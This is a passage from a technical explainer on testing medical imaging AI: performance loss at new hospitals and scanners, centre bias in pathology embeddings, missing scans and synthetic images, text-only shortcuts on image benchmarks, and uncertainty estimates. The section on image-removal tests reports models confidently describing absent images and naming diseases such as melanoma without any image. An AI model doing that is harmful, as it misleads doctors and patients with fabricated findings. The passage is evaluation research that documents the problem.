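Testers can remove some differences between hospitals by matching. They select patients so that age, sex, disease stage and prevalence are the same in both groups, then compare the model's results. Zech and colleagues, for example, balanced a training set so that prevalence was the same at both hospitals and in both sexes. Matching is easy to explain, but it discards every patient who has no counterpart.

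Reweighting keeps all the patients but counts some more than others. If z is a patient group, A is the original hospital and B is the new one, each patient from A gets the weight

$$w(z) = \frac{P_B(z)}{P_A(z)}$$

so that the groups have the same proportions as at B. Suppose a model finds 95% of advanced cancers and 75% of early ones at hospital A, where 70% of cancers are advanced. Its sensitivity there is 89%. At hospital B, only 40% are advanced, so the expected sensitivity is 83% if nothing else has changed. If the model actually reaches 80% at B, then 6 of the 9 points lost come from the earlier stage of the cancers, and the other 3 need another explanation, such as the scanner.

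Both methods correct only for recorded differences. If hospital B's patients are also heavier and neither hospital recorded body weight, the 3-point difference could still come from the patients. Reweighting can't help if hospital A had no children and hospital B is a children's hospital. Large weights also make the result less certain, and in the example, 200 reweighted cancers are only about as informative as 140 unweighted ones. Reweighting can't correct for different labelling habits, so the same readers should relabel a sample of images from both hospitals.

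### How much performance models typically lose

The most useful figures come from studies that tested the same model internally and externally. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, found 86 such algorithms in papers from 2015 to 2021. The losses below are on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Change at the external site | Algorithms | Share |
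|---|---|---|
| No loss | 16 | 19% |
| Loss below 0.05 | 28 | 33% |
| Loss from 0.05 to just under 0.10 | 21 | 24% |
| Loss of 0.10 or more | 21 | 24% |

If moving to a new hospital made no difference, about half of the scores would fall by chance, so a fall in 81% of them is strong evidence of a real effect. Yu and colleagues found no association between the size of the loss and any study characteristic they examined, so developers can't use those characteristics to predict it. The figures also mix different measures and diseases, and the external data sets were typically smaller than the internal ones, which makes estimates of individual losses less precise. Publication bias may hide some of the worst results. Yu and colleagues advise caution when an algorithm does better on external data, because test images may have leaked into training or the external patients may be unrepresentative.

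*Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of 535 studies from 2015 to 2019, found 77 that allowed a direct comparison. Performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. The average loss is modest, but the result at any one hospital may be very different. Models for intensive care, most of which don't use images, show a similar pattern. According to *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (2025), their AUC fell by 0.037 on average at new hospitals. About half lost more than 0.05, and 5.5% gained more than 0.05.

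Newer imaging reviews are narrower. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) includes only six studies. In one, the AUC of a chest CT model fell from 0.91 to 0.90. In another, the AUC of a commercial prostate MRI system fell from 0.95 to 0.91.

Several meta-analyses pool the internal results and the external results separately:

- *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* (2022) gives a sensitivity of 89% internally and 83% externally, with specificity of 83% and 85%.
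- *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* (2026) gives a sensitivity of 77% internally and 73% externally. The external AUCs also tended to fall between 2019 and 2026, while the internal ones rose slightly.
- *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026), on retinal photographs, found a sensitivity of 91% in studies with external validation and 90% in studies without it.

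These comparisons are mostly between different models, so the gap doesn't measure how much any one model's performance dropped. For example, the retinal result could have occurred even if every externally tested model lost several points, provided those models were better to begin with.

### Scanner and software changes in mammography

How well a threshold transfers can depend on the new scanner. In the mammography study by Roschewitz and colleagues, a threshold chosen on a Hologic scanner gave a Youden's index of 0.644 on a GE scanner and 0.599 on a Siemens scanner. On an IMS Giotto scanner the index was 0.295, even though the AUC held steady. The index can also stay the same while sensitivity and specificity change. A model that goes from 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity to 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity keeps an index of 0.60 but misses 50% more cancers.

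The IMS Giotto images came from Hungary and all the others from the UK, so the largest shift involved a change of country as well as scanner. The simulated software update is clearer evidence because sharpening was the only difference between the old and new images, but it only approximates an update a manufacturer might release.

To realign the scores, Roschewitz and colleagues replace each new score s with

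$$s' = F_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\left(F_{\text{new}}(s)\right)$$

where F is the share of scores at or below a given value on the reference scanner or the new one. A score higher than 95% of those on the new scanner becomes the score that was higher than 95% of those on the old one. As few as 250 screening cases without diagnoses were enough. The method assumes that cancer is about equally common in both groups. If the new site really had twice as many cancers, realignment would still flag the same share of patients as before and could miss many of the extra cases. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore advise resampling the reference cases to match the new prevalence, if anyone knows it. Realignment also can't repair a model whose AUC has fallen.

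A scanner's brand is only one of the things that can vary. Each mammography manufacturer has its own processing software, and *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026) notes that hospitals often run different versions, with settings that some suppliers adjust to local preferences. A test labelled "four vendors" may therefore cover only four combinations of machine, software version and settings. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, a 2025 study of breast ultrasound at several centres, examined a real software update and found that some models transferred well and others poorly.

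### Pathology models that encode the medical centre

A pathology foundation model turns a small patch of a tissue slide into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other developers use to build classifiers. If the embedding records which laboratory stained the slide, every classifier built on it could learn the same shortcut. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten of these models on 2,000 patches, with five cancer types from five centres.

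For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and calculated a robustness index,

$$R_{50} = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

with both counts summed over all the patches. A high value means that biology determines which patches count as similar. Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only model above 1. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the 0.84 of the version it was meant to improve on. A simple classifier could name the centre from Phikon-v2's embeddings with 99.3% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 83%.

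The index needs to be read together with accuracy. On this set of patches, embeddings made of random numbers would also score about 1, because two random patches are as likely to share a cancer type as a centre. Nine of the ten models scored below 1, although their embeddings contain far more useful information than random numbers do.

An embedding can encode which centre a patch came from without harming diagnosis, as long as the classifier ignores that information. To see whether the centre contributed to errors, de Jong and colleagues examined the mistakes of a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours. For each mistake, they looked at the neighbours that had the wrong type the classifier chose. If the centre made no difference, one in five of these neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones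 did. This is good evidence that the centre caused errors in this simple classifier, but a classifier that learns which numbers in the embedding to ignore might do better.

PathoROB, a public benchmark, extends the approach to 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Its version of the index can't exceed 1, so the values aren't comparable with those above. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) used a different measure to compare 20 models on three benchmarks. It ranked them in nearly the same order each time, with a correlation of about 0.90, so the differences between models are unlikely to be specific to one data set. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) reports both each model's accuracy and how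 strongly it groups images by centre, which makes it easier to spot a model that is accurate only at familiar centres.

Extra training can at least partly fix the problem. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, it raised every model's PathoROB index by 0.048 to 0.366, and most ended up near 0.9. The embeddings still separated the biological classes about as well as before. This is important because a model could also reach a good index by discarding information about the disease along with information about the centre.

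### What "multi-centre data" can mean

An abstract that mentions "multi-centre data" may describe any of three studies:

| What the researchers did | What the test set contains | Does it test transfer to a new centre? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled all the images and split them at random | New patients from centres the model has seen | No |
| Split the data by centre | Patients from centres left out of training | Yes |
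| Trained on one collection and tested on a separate one | Patients from a wholly external source | Yes |

Zech and colleagues measured their AUC of 0.931 on a pooled test set whose patients were not in the training data but came from the same two hospitals. Adding more hospitals to a random split gives the model more varied training data, which may well make it more robust, but testing on that split can't show whether it did.

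Some test sets mix images from familiar and new scanners. *Standardized Assessment of Automatic Segmentation of White Matter Hyperintensities* (2019) describes a contest for outlining white-matter lesions on brain MRI. The contest had 110 test images, 90 from the three scanners in the training data and 20 from two others. If a model had an average Dice score of 0.80 on the familiar scanners and 0.60 on the new ones, its overall average would be 0.76. A reader would need the two results separately to see the drop on new scanners.

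The word "validation" can mislead because machine-learning papers often use it for the data on which developers tune a model. A centre left out of training no longer provides an independent test if developers repeatedly check their results on it and keep the version that does best there. The methods section should name the centres that supplied the training, tuning and test images, and state when the developers first ran the model on images from the test centre.

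## Testing with missing scans, views and clinical data

Hospitals differ in which scans they take as well as in how they take them. One hospital may end every brain MRI with a contrast-enhanced sequence while another skips it to save time, and a patient at either may ask to stop halfway through. A model that expects four MRI sequences, two mammogram views or a set of blood results will eventually have to work without some of them.

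Missing inputs and degraded inputs need separate tests. In *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) ran both on a model that predicts death within 48 hours from a chest X-ray, vital signs over time, clinical text and structured records. Its AUC was 0.869 with all four inputs, 0.856 on average when one was degraded, and 0.798 on average when at least one was missing.

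The model leaves out an empty input, but a degraded input still reaches the network. The model gives each input a reliability weight between 0 and 1, which is meant to reduce the influence of unreliable inputs. In a second task, detecting an enlarged heart from an X-ray, an ECG and laboratory values, the ECG's weight fell from 0.45 to 0.36 as Palo and colleagues added noise to it. Under the strongest noise, the weight rose to 0.51, even though the model's AUC for noisy ECGs was lowest at that level. A model that copes well with a missing ECG can therefore still perform badly when the ECG is noisy.

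A black image left by a failed transfer falls between the two cases, because the software finds a file with nothing in it. Testers should include a few of these images.

### Why scans are missing

Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms by what the chance of a gap depends on:

| Mechanism | What the chance of a gap depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the patient | A storage fault deletes some files |
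| Missing at random | Only recorded information | Radiographers omit contrast when the recorded kidney function is poor |
| Missing not at random | The absent scan's content or the diagnosis, even after allowing for what was recorded | A patient with a painful fracture can't turn for the side view, and nobody records the pain |

In symbols, let R be 1 if the scan is present and 0 if it is absent. X_obs is what the hospital recorded, X_mis is what the absent scan would have shown, and Y is the diagnosis. The second mechanism means that

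$$P(R = 0 \mid X_{obs}, X_{mis}, Y) = P(R = 0 \mid X_{obs})$$

Under the first, the right-hand side is a constant. Under the third, the equation fails.

Whether missing contrast-enhanced MRI scans are missing at random can depend on what else the data include. Lee and Choi (2026) note in *Spatio-Temporal Mixture-of-Modality-Experts Diffusion* that kidney disease and an earlier allergic reaction are both reasons to avoid gadolinium, the usual contrast agent. If the data include kidney function and it fully explains who got contrast, the scans are missing at random. If the data contain only images, the same scans may be missing not at random, because kidney disease can also affect the patient's diagnosis and what the scan would have shown.

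A tester can often rule out that scans are missing completely at random. If 30% of patients without a contrast scan have kidney disease and only 4% of the others do, the gaps are clearly not random. But the data alone can't show whether the gaps depend only on recorded information, such as kidney disease, or also on what the missing scans would have shown, because checking that would require the scans that were never taken. The tester has to ask the people who run the scanner why they leave sequences out.

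### Refusing, filling the gap or training for it

When an input is missing, the safest response is for the software to refuse to give a result, as long as a person then reads the scan. But if 15% of patients lack a sequence, the AI helps none of them, and they may be sicker than the rest. The software also has to detect the problem, and while it can easily detect an empty slot, it may miss a T2 image mislabeled as FLAIR.

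Many systems replace a missing image with zeros, which a network may not distinguish from real image data. Zero may represent black or average brightness, depending on how the developer scaled the images. A FLAIR image full of zeros contains no bright spots, so a network trained to detect bright lesions may classify it as healthy. Using an average of the training images causes a similar problem, because lesions sit in different places in different patients and fade out of the average.

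Replacing missing clinical data with the average assigns typical kidney function to a patient whose kidney function was never measured. Developers can add a flag that marks the value as missing, as Palo and colleagues did for each of 50 laboratory values. The flag is itself informative, because doctors tend to order a test when they are worried. A model that relies on this pattern may make errors at a hospital that orders the test for everyone.

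Another response is modality dropout, in which the developer removes inputs at random during training so that the network learns to use whatever remains. Palo and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in whether they were trained this way. On their validation data, modality dropout raised the average AUC on incomplete cases from 0.786 to 0.812 for predicting death, and from 0.712 to 0.720 for detecting an enlarged heart.

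The network learns from the gaps the developer simulates, though, and real inputs tend to go missing together. Lee and Choi dropped each of six inputs independently, with a probability of 30%. Two of the six need contrast, so a patient who can't have it lacks both. Exactly those two are missing in about 2% of training examples (0.3² × 0.7⁴). A network trained this way will also give an answer when the remaining scans can't support one, unless the developer adds a rule to stop it.

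### How a synthetic scan can lose the lesion

Some systems generate the missing scan from the available ones. Everything in the synthetic scan comes from those scans and from what the network learned from other patients, so it cannot reliably show a tumour feature that leaves no trace on the available scans.

Training tends to push the guess towards the typical patient. Suppose that, among training patients whose tumours look a certain way without contrast, 30% have tumours that light up with contrast. A network that minimises the average absolute error in brightness does best by predicting the median at each pixel, which here is a dark tumour, since most do not light up. Developers often add a second network that penalises artificial-looking images, but it would not correct this error, because a dark tumour also looks real. For the 30%, the output would be a sharp, believable scan without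 the sign that the contrast was meant to reveal.

PMM-Synth, which can generate any of six brain MRI sequences from the others, combines these two kinds of penalty. *Towards Personalized Multi-Modal MRI Synthesis across Heterogeneous Datasets* (Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) shows a patient in whom three other methods missed the tumour's enhancement and a fourth reproduced it inaccurately. PMM-Synth came closer to the real scan. Average image similarity (SSIM) on that task was nearly the same, however, at 0.930 for PMM-Synth and 0.925 for FTN, one of the three methods that missed the enhancement.

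Segmentation models also outlined tumours more accurately when PMM-Synth supplied a missing fourth sequence than when a separate model worked from the three real ones. This is consistent with the point about new measurements, because the generator learned from four data sets, and what it learned about tumours in general can help to interpret the three real scans.

To find out whether doctors could use the images, Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues ran a reader study with 20 patients who had glioma, a type of brain tumour. Two radiologists wrote reports on four versions of each patient's MRI. One version had six real sequences, and in the others PMM-Synth had generated three, four or five of them. The radiologists saw the versions in random order, with time in between, and didn't know which sequences were real. The researchers then compared each report with the one that the same radiologist had written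 on the real scans:

| Real sequences | Similarity of findings (radiologist 1, 2) | F1 for diagnoses (radiologist 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| T1, T2 and FLAIR | 0.974, 0.871 | 0.886, 0.945 |
| T1 and T2 | 0.972, 0.893 | 0.849, 0.982 |
| T1 only | 0.843, 0.860 | 0.857, 0.962 |

Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the diagnoses held up even when only T1 was real, but in one of their example cases the first radiologist's suspected grade changed. On the real scans, this radiologist described a 49 by 22 mm tumour with small areas of marked enhancement and suspected grade III. When only T1 was real, the same radiologist measured 36 by 19 mm, saw no definite enhancement and reported a low-grade tumour. The case was evidently difficult, since the second radiologist called it low-grade on the real scans too. But a change in the suspected grade could affect treatment, and even one such case among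 20 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 25%.

The study also lacks two useful comparisons. Radiologists don't write identical reports when they read the same real scans twice, so a repeat reading would show how much of the difference comes from the synthetic images. Neither radiologist read the real T1, T2 and FLAIR sequences alone, so the study can't show that adding synthetic ones improved their diagnoses.

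### Deleting scans from complete studies

The usual test takes patients who had every scan and removes some of them:

1. Select complete studies with reliable answers.
2. List the combinations to test. Four sequences give 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations with at least one sequence, of which 14 are incomplete. Six sequences give 63, so the tester may have to choose the ones that occur at the hospital.
3. Delete each missing sequence together with everything derived from it.
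4. Run the unchanged model on every combination, at the threshold that the clinic will use, and count refusals.
5. Compare each result with the complete one, patient by patient, and report every combination separately.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. For two of their data sets, Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues aligned all sequences to T1 and used T1 to separate the brain from the skull in every other image. So when they generated FLAIR from T2 alone, they had already used T1 to prepare the T2 image. A hospital without T1 couldn't do that.

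An average over all combinations of available inputs gives rare combinations the same weight as common ones. In the study by Palo and colleagues, the mortality model's AUC was 0.843 with three of the four inputs, 0.805 with two and 0.743 with one. The overall AUC of 0.798 averages the results for 14 combinations, four of which contain a single input. For a hospital whose patients rarely lack more than one input, 0.843 would be more informative.

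Lee and Choi tested 16 combinations of six inputs. Their model, ST-MoME, estimates three maps that normally require a dynamic contrast scan, in which the machine takes repeated images as contrast flows through the brain. One map shows how readily contrast leaks out of blood vessels (K^trans), and the others show how much of the tissue is blood plasma (v_p) and how much is space outside the cells (v_e). The data came from 386 patients at one institution, 126 of them in the test set. The error measure was

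$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{\sum_k (t_k - m_k)^2}{\sum_k (t_k - \bar{t})^2}$$

where t is the true value at each point k in the brain, m is the model's estimate and t̄ is the true average. A perfect map scores 0. A map that showed the true average everywhere, with no detail at all, would score 1.

| Model and inputs | K^trans | v_p | v_e |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MoME, all six inputs | 1.31 | 2.21 | 0.76 |
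| ST-MoME, without the two contrast-based inputs | 1.44 | 2.01 | 0.85 |
| Zero-filling network, all six inputs | 2.65 | 6.84 | 2.18 |
| Zero-filling network, without the two contrast-based inputs | 2.65 | 6.89 | 2.16 |

ST-MoME had the lowest error of the five methods for v_p and v_e in all 16 combinations, and was a close third on average for K^trans. But its error was above 1 for two of the three maps even with every input available. The zero-filling network changed least when inputs were missing, so it would rank as the more robust model if only that change were measured, but it was by far the less accurate of the two in the table.

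Testers should score the tumour separately, because whole-brain figures can also hide errors there. ST-MoME's v_p error was slightly lower without the contrast-based inputs than with them, but Lee and Choi saw in the maps that the model tended to overestimate values in the tumour, particularly for K^trans. With T1 alone, parts of the tumour core that should have been bright came out dark and vice versa.

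### Patients who really lack the scan

Randomly deleting scans from complete imaging studies simulates a storage fault. In the study by Lee and Choi, some combinations of scans were meant to represent patients who couldn't have contrast because of their kidneys, but all 386 patients had received it, so the test included no such patients.

Here is an invented example of how much that can matter. A model finds liver tumours on MRI, and contrast helps it mainly with small ones. Among patients who had contrast, 80% of tumours are large. Patients with kidney disease can't have contrast, but they have more check-ups, so doctors find their tumours earlier and only 30% are large.

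| Input | Sensitivity, large tumours | Sensitivity, small tumours | Patients who had contrast (80% large) | Patients who can't have it (30% large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sequences | 95% | 70% | 90% | 77.5% (if they could have had it) |
| No contrast sequence | 94% | 59% | 87% | 69.5% |

The tester deletes the contrast sequence from the complete studies, and sensitivity falls from 90% to 87%. The model passes because the limit is a 5-point drop. In the patients who actually lack the scan, sensitivity is 69.5%, which is 20.5 points below the original figure. Of that drop, 12.5 points arise because their tumours are smaller and would have been harder to find even with contrast, and the other 8 come from the missing scan. The deletion test underestimated the effect of the missing scan, at 3 points instead of 8, because most of the patients with complete studies had large tumours.

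The best remedy is to test the model on patients who lacked the scan, using biopsies or later scans to establish the right answers. If there are too few of these patients, the tester can reweight the complete studies to match them on tumour size, age and kidney function. But reweighting cannot represent patients with severe kidney disease if none of them ever received contrast, because there are no complete studies of such patients.

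### Removing the image from a model that also reads text

A small loss of accuracy when an input is missing or replaced can also mean that the model wasn't using that input. In the enlarged-heart task, Palo and colleagues replaced every laboratory value with a random number, and the AUC was 0.769, compared with 0.758 for the real values. Leaving out the laboratory data gave 0.766, so the real values had added nothing measurable to the model's accuracy.

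For models that answer written questions about an image, the main reason to test without the image is to check whether the model uses it at all. If a model scores the same without the X-ray, it must have got its answers from the text. An unchanged score is therefore a bad sign here, although it would be a good sign for a model tested with one MRI sequence missing.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran this test on six models with multiple-choice questions that combine a short case description with one or more images. They used 743 questions and 1,141 questions from sets named after the medical journals NEJM and JAMA, respectively. They also picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each of these has five options, so guessing would get about 20% right. The table shows the percentage answered correctly with and without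 the image for five of the models. The sixth, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly either way.

| Model | NEJM, with / without | JAMA, with / without | Image required, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 / 67.6 | 86.6 / 82.9 | 66.3 / 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 65.0 | 84.8 / 74.9 | 67.4 / 37.1 |
| o3 | 80.9 / 67.0 | 84.8 / 82.7 | 61.7 / 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 / 66.5 | 80.5 / 78.4 | 58.9 / 33.7 |
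| GPT-4o | 66.9 / 37.3 | 69.9 / 68.9 | 46.3 / 3.4 |

GPT-4o had the lowest score, 3.4%, but its behaviour was arguably the best, because it often refused to answer when the image was missing and each refusal counted as an error. Refusals should be counted separately here too.

These figures come from the 2025 preprint. A journal version probably appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 26 June 2026, when cardiologist Eric Topol posted on X that the journal had published stress tests of GPT-5, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models. Topol (2026) doesn't give the paper's title, and the preprint has no results for Claude 3.5, so the published figures may differ.

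*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with them. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones at the upper end.

That ratio does not correct for guessing. On questions with four options, a model that scores 50% with images and 25% without them keeps half of its accuracy, even though guessing alone would score 25%. On the 175 questions that require an image, GPT-5 kept 57% of its accuracy when the images were removed. It kept 38% after the 20% expected by chance was subtracted from both scores.

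The wording of the request also affects the result. Asadi and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they told the model there was no image and asked it to guess. A tester who words the request this way may therefore underestimate how much the model can get from the text when it answers as if it had the image.

Asadi and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out test questions, it scored higher than every leading image-reading model they compared it with, and higher than radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described what the X-rays supposedly showed, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

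### What this shows about the benchmarks and the models

The text-only result shows that a model can get the top score on ReXVQA without seeing an X-ray, so the top score doesn't demonstrate an ability to read X-rays. We can conclude much less from this about the image-reading models. The text-only model had trained on thousands of questions from the same benchmark, so it could learn which answers tend to go with which wording. The radiologists had no such preparation, and they would presumably do far better than the text-only model on new questions without those patterns.

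The two journal sets differ in the same way. Most models' scores fell little on JAMA when the images were removed, and clinicians who rated the benchmarks for Gu and colleagues judged its questions mostly answerable from the text. Relying on the text is sometimes reasonable, since a history of fever and a productive cough makes pneumonia more likely and a doctor would use it. Testing doctors without the images would show how much of a model's score reflects sensible use of the history.

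The answer options can also give clues. Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options in the 175 image-dependent questions with options from unrelated questions. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the level of random guessing. With images, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%. The original wrong options had therefore helped the model guess, perhaps because it had seen the questions online or because question writers choose wrong answers in predictable ways.

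A more worrying finding for clinics is that models often describe images they were never given. Asadi and colleagues wrote questions about images in 20 categories but attached no images. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the absent image more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

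They also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five types of medical image without attaching one, 200 times for each type. It named diseases more often than it answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, and these included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose skin photograph fails to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis. Software that checks for an attached image before it calls the model would prevent this particular error.

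In the tests by Gu and colleagues, the prompt told the models to reply only with an option, so they had little opportunity to say that an image was missing. But when the researchers replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", GPT-5's accuracy without images rose from 37.7% to 42.9%. So it can't have chosen "Unknown" very often, although that was the most sensible answer available.

On questions that required an image, GPT-5 scored almost 29 points higher with it than without it, so these results don't prove that the models ignore images when they have them. In a more direct test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions so that one of the wrong options became correct, and left the text unchanged. GPT-5 scored 83.3% on the original questions and 51.7% on the altered ones. Gu and colleagues take such drops as evidence that models rely on learned links between images and answers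 instead of interpreting the images, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder.

The two scores also support a more favourable conclusion, that the image must have changed many of the answers given by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. A model that ignored the image would be as likely to give a particular answer in one version as in the other. Because the correct answer differs between the versions, its two scores couldn't add up to more than 100%, apart from chance variation. GPT-5's scores add up to 135%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 128% and o3's to 129%. GPT-4o's add up to only 78%, so they don't show whether the image changed many of its answers.

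Gu and colleagues' overall robustness score combines these two uses of image removal. Losing accuracy when the image is removed lowers one of the score's five parts, and beating chance without the image on questions that require it lowers another. A model that never used an image would get the maximum of 1.0 on the first part, and GPT-5 gets about 0.93.

Developers have since released newer versions of most of these models, which may invent images at different rates. Asadi and colleagues found that newer versions sometimes did so more often than older ones. The benchmarks' weaknesses will inflate any new model's scores until someone rewrites or removes the questions.

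## How uncertainty estimates are produced

The tests described so far measure how often a model is wrong across many patients. Developers use uncertainty estimates to try to show doctors whether the model is likely to be wrong about a particular patient. Some estimates take a single subtraction, while others require training ten networks.

Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and test-time augmentation come up repeatedly in recent reviews, though the reviews don't count how many studies use each method. *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, a 2026 study of radiotherapy outcomes, calls all three established, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation* covers them alongside methods that need only one pass through the network. Studies may rarely report any of them. In *Show and tell*, Marconi and Cabitza (2025) searched nine medical informatics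 journals from 2010 to 2023 and found uncertainty quantification in 0.3% of machine-learning articles. That figure is probably an undercount, because their search would miss articles that used the term "uncertainty estimation" instead, and it is weak evidence about imaging journals.

### Ambiguous images and gaps in training

Researchers usually distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image. On a blurred CT scan, for example, a small nodule and a blood vessel may look the same to anyone. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model learned, such as when a model trained on adults receives a child's X-ray. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, so the distinction would be useful if developers could measure it.

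Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate in practice. *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation* lists ambiguous annotation as a source of aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement between annotators as a source of epistemic uncertainty, although these are often the same thing. A second scan with contrast might resolve an ambiguity in the first, so whether the ambiguity is permanent depends on what counts as the input. Any estimate of an image's ambiguity also comes from a model trained on limited data, so gaps in that data distort the estimate too.

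*Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (2025) treats model uncertainty and image uncertainty as entangled, so it uses a single overall figure. *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that recent studies have cast doubt on whether the usual way of separating them works on complex data such as medical images. A product that claims to show them separately therefore needs evidence for the split as well as for the total.

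### The model's own probability

The cheapest estimate uses the probability that a classifier already produces. The network gives each class c a raw score z, and a standard formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}} \qquad\qquad u = 1 - \max_c p_c$$

The temperature T is normally 1, and u is the uncertainty. A model that gives pneumonia 95% has an uncertainty of 0.05. Another option is the entropy,

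$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes are equal. With two classes, u and H always rank patients in the same order.

Neural networks often give probabilities that are too extreme. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for modern networks in 2017, corrects this by dividing the network's raw scores by a single number, T, before converting them to probabilities. The developer takes held-out cases with known answers and finds the value of T that makes those answers most probable. If the raw scores are 3 for disease and 0 for no disease, the probability of disease is 95% at T = 1 and 82% at T = 2. The correction takes almost no computing time and leaves the network unchanged.

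Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every patient, though, and *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models* points out that it adds no information about any individual case. In a two-class model, scaling does not change how patients rank by confidence, so a wrong answer that ranked among the most confident still does. The clinic also has to convert its operating threshold. At T = 2, a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.40, and keeping it at 0.30 would flag more patients.

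The measure u also doesn't account for the operating threshold. Suppose a screening model flags every patient at or above 10%. A patient at 9% falls just below the threshold, but u is only 0.09, which suggests high certainty. The value of u is highest for patients near 50%, whom the model flags anyway. Distance from the operating threshold is a better measure for finding decisions that could easily have gone the other way.

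### Repeating the prediction

The three established methods all make several predictions for the same patient and measure how much they differ. With N predictions p₁ to p_N for the probability of disease, the average becomes the final prediction and the standard deviation measures the spread:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n \qquad\qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(p_n - \bar p)^2}$$

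The methods differ in what they change from one prediction to the next. The last column gives the numbers used in *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), which compares uncertainty methods on retinal photographs.

| Method | What changes | Extra training | Predictions per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | A random choice of network units to switch off | None, if the network already uses dropout | 50 |
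| Deep ensemble | The trained model | One run for each member | 5 |
| Test-time augmentation | The image | None | 20 |

**Monte Carlo dropout** runs the same image through a network many times, with a different random share of the network's units switched off each time. Dropout, the switching off of units, is normally used only in training, to keep the network from depending too heavily on any one unit. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that leaving it on after training approximates a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of plausible values for each weight instead of one.

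The main drawback of running repeated passes is the extra time. In *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal, 2026), one pass over a slice of simulated brain MRI took about 11 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and 30 passes took about 0.4 seconds. At that rate, a 200-slice scan would take about 2 seconds with one pass per slice and about 80 seconds with 30.

Developers can't choose the number of passes from accuracy alone, because the average prediction stabilises after fewer passes than the spread does. *TrustNet*, a network that detects strokes on CT, used 20 passes because accuracy levelled off at about 10. With 10 passes, though, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter, and with 50 by about a tenth.

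The spread also depends on the share of units switched off. The radiotherapy study tried shares from 10% to 50% and kept the one with the best AUC on its validation patients. That is a reasonable way to get an accurate model, but a higher share generally widens the spread, so the uncertainty estimate partly reflects a setting chosen for another purpose. The spread also depends on which layers use dropout. Jebeli and colleagues used it only in the final layer, so the spread across their 50 passes couldn't reflect uncertainty about the features that the rest of the network extracts. Spreads from different models therefore aren't directly comparable.

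**Deep ensembles.** Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed these in 2017. The developer trains several networks on the same task from different random starting weights, then runs all of them on each image. This makes use of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, by treating disagreement between the networks on a new image as a warning. Here are the outputs of five networks for three invented patients:

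| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five outputs | 0.92, 0.85, 0.78, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.74, 0.74, 0.74, 0.74, 0.74 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.70, 0.06 |
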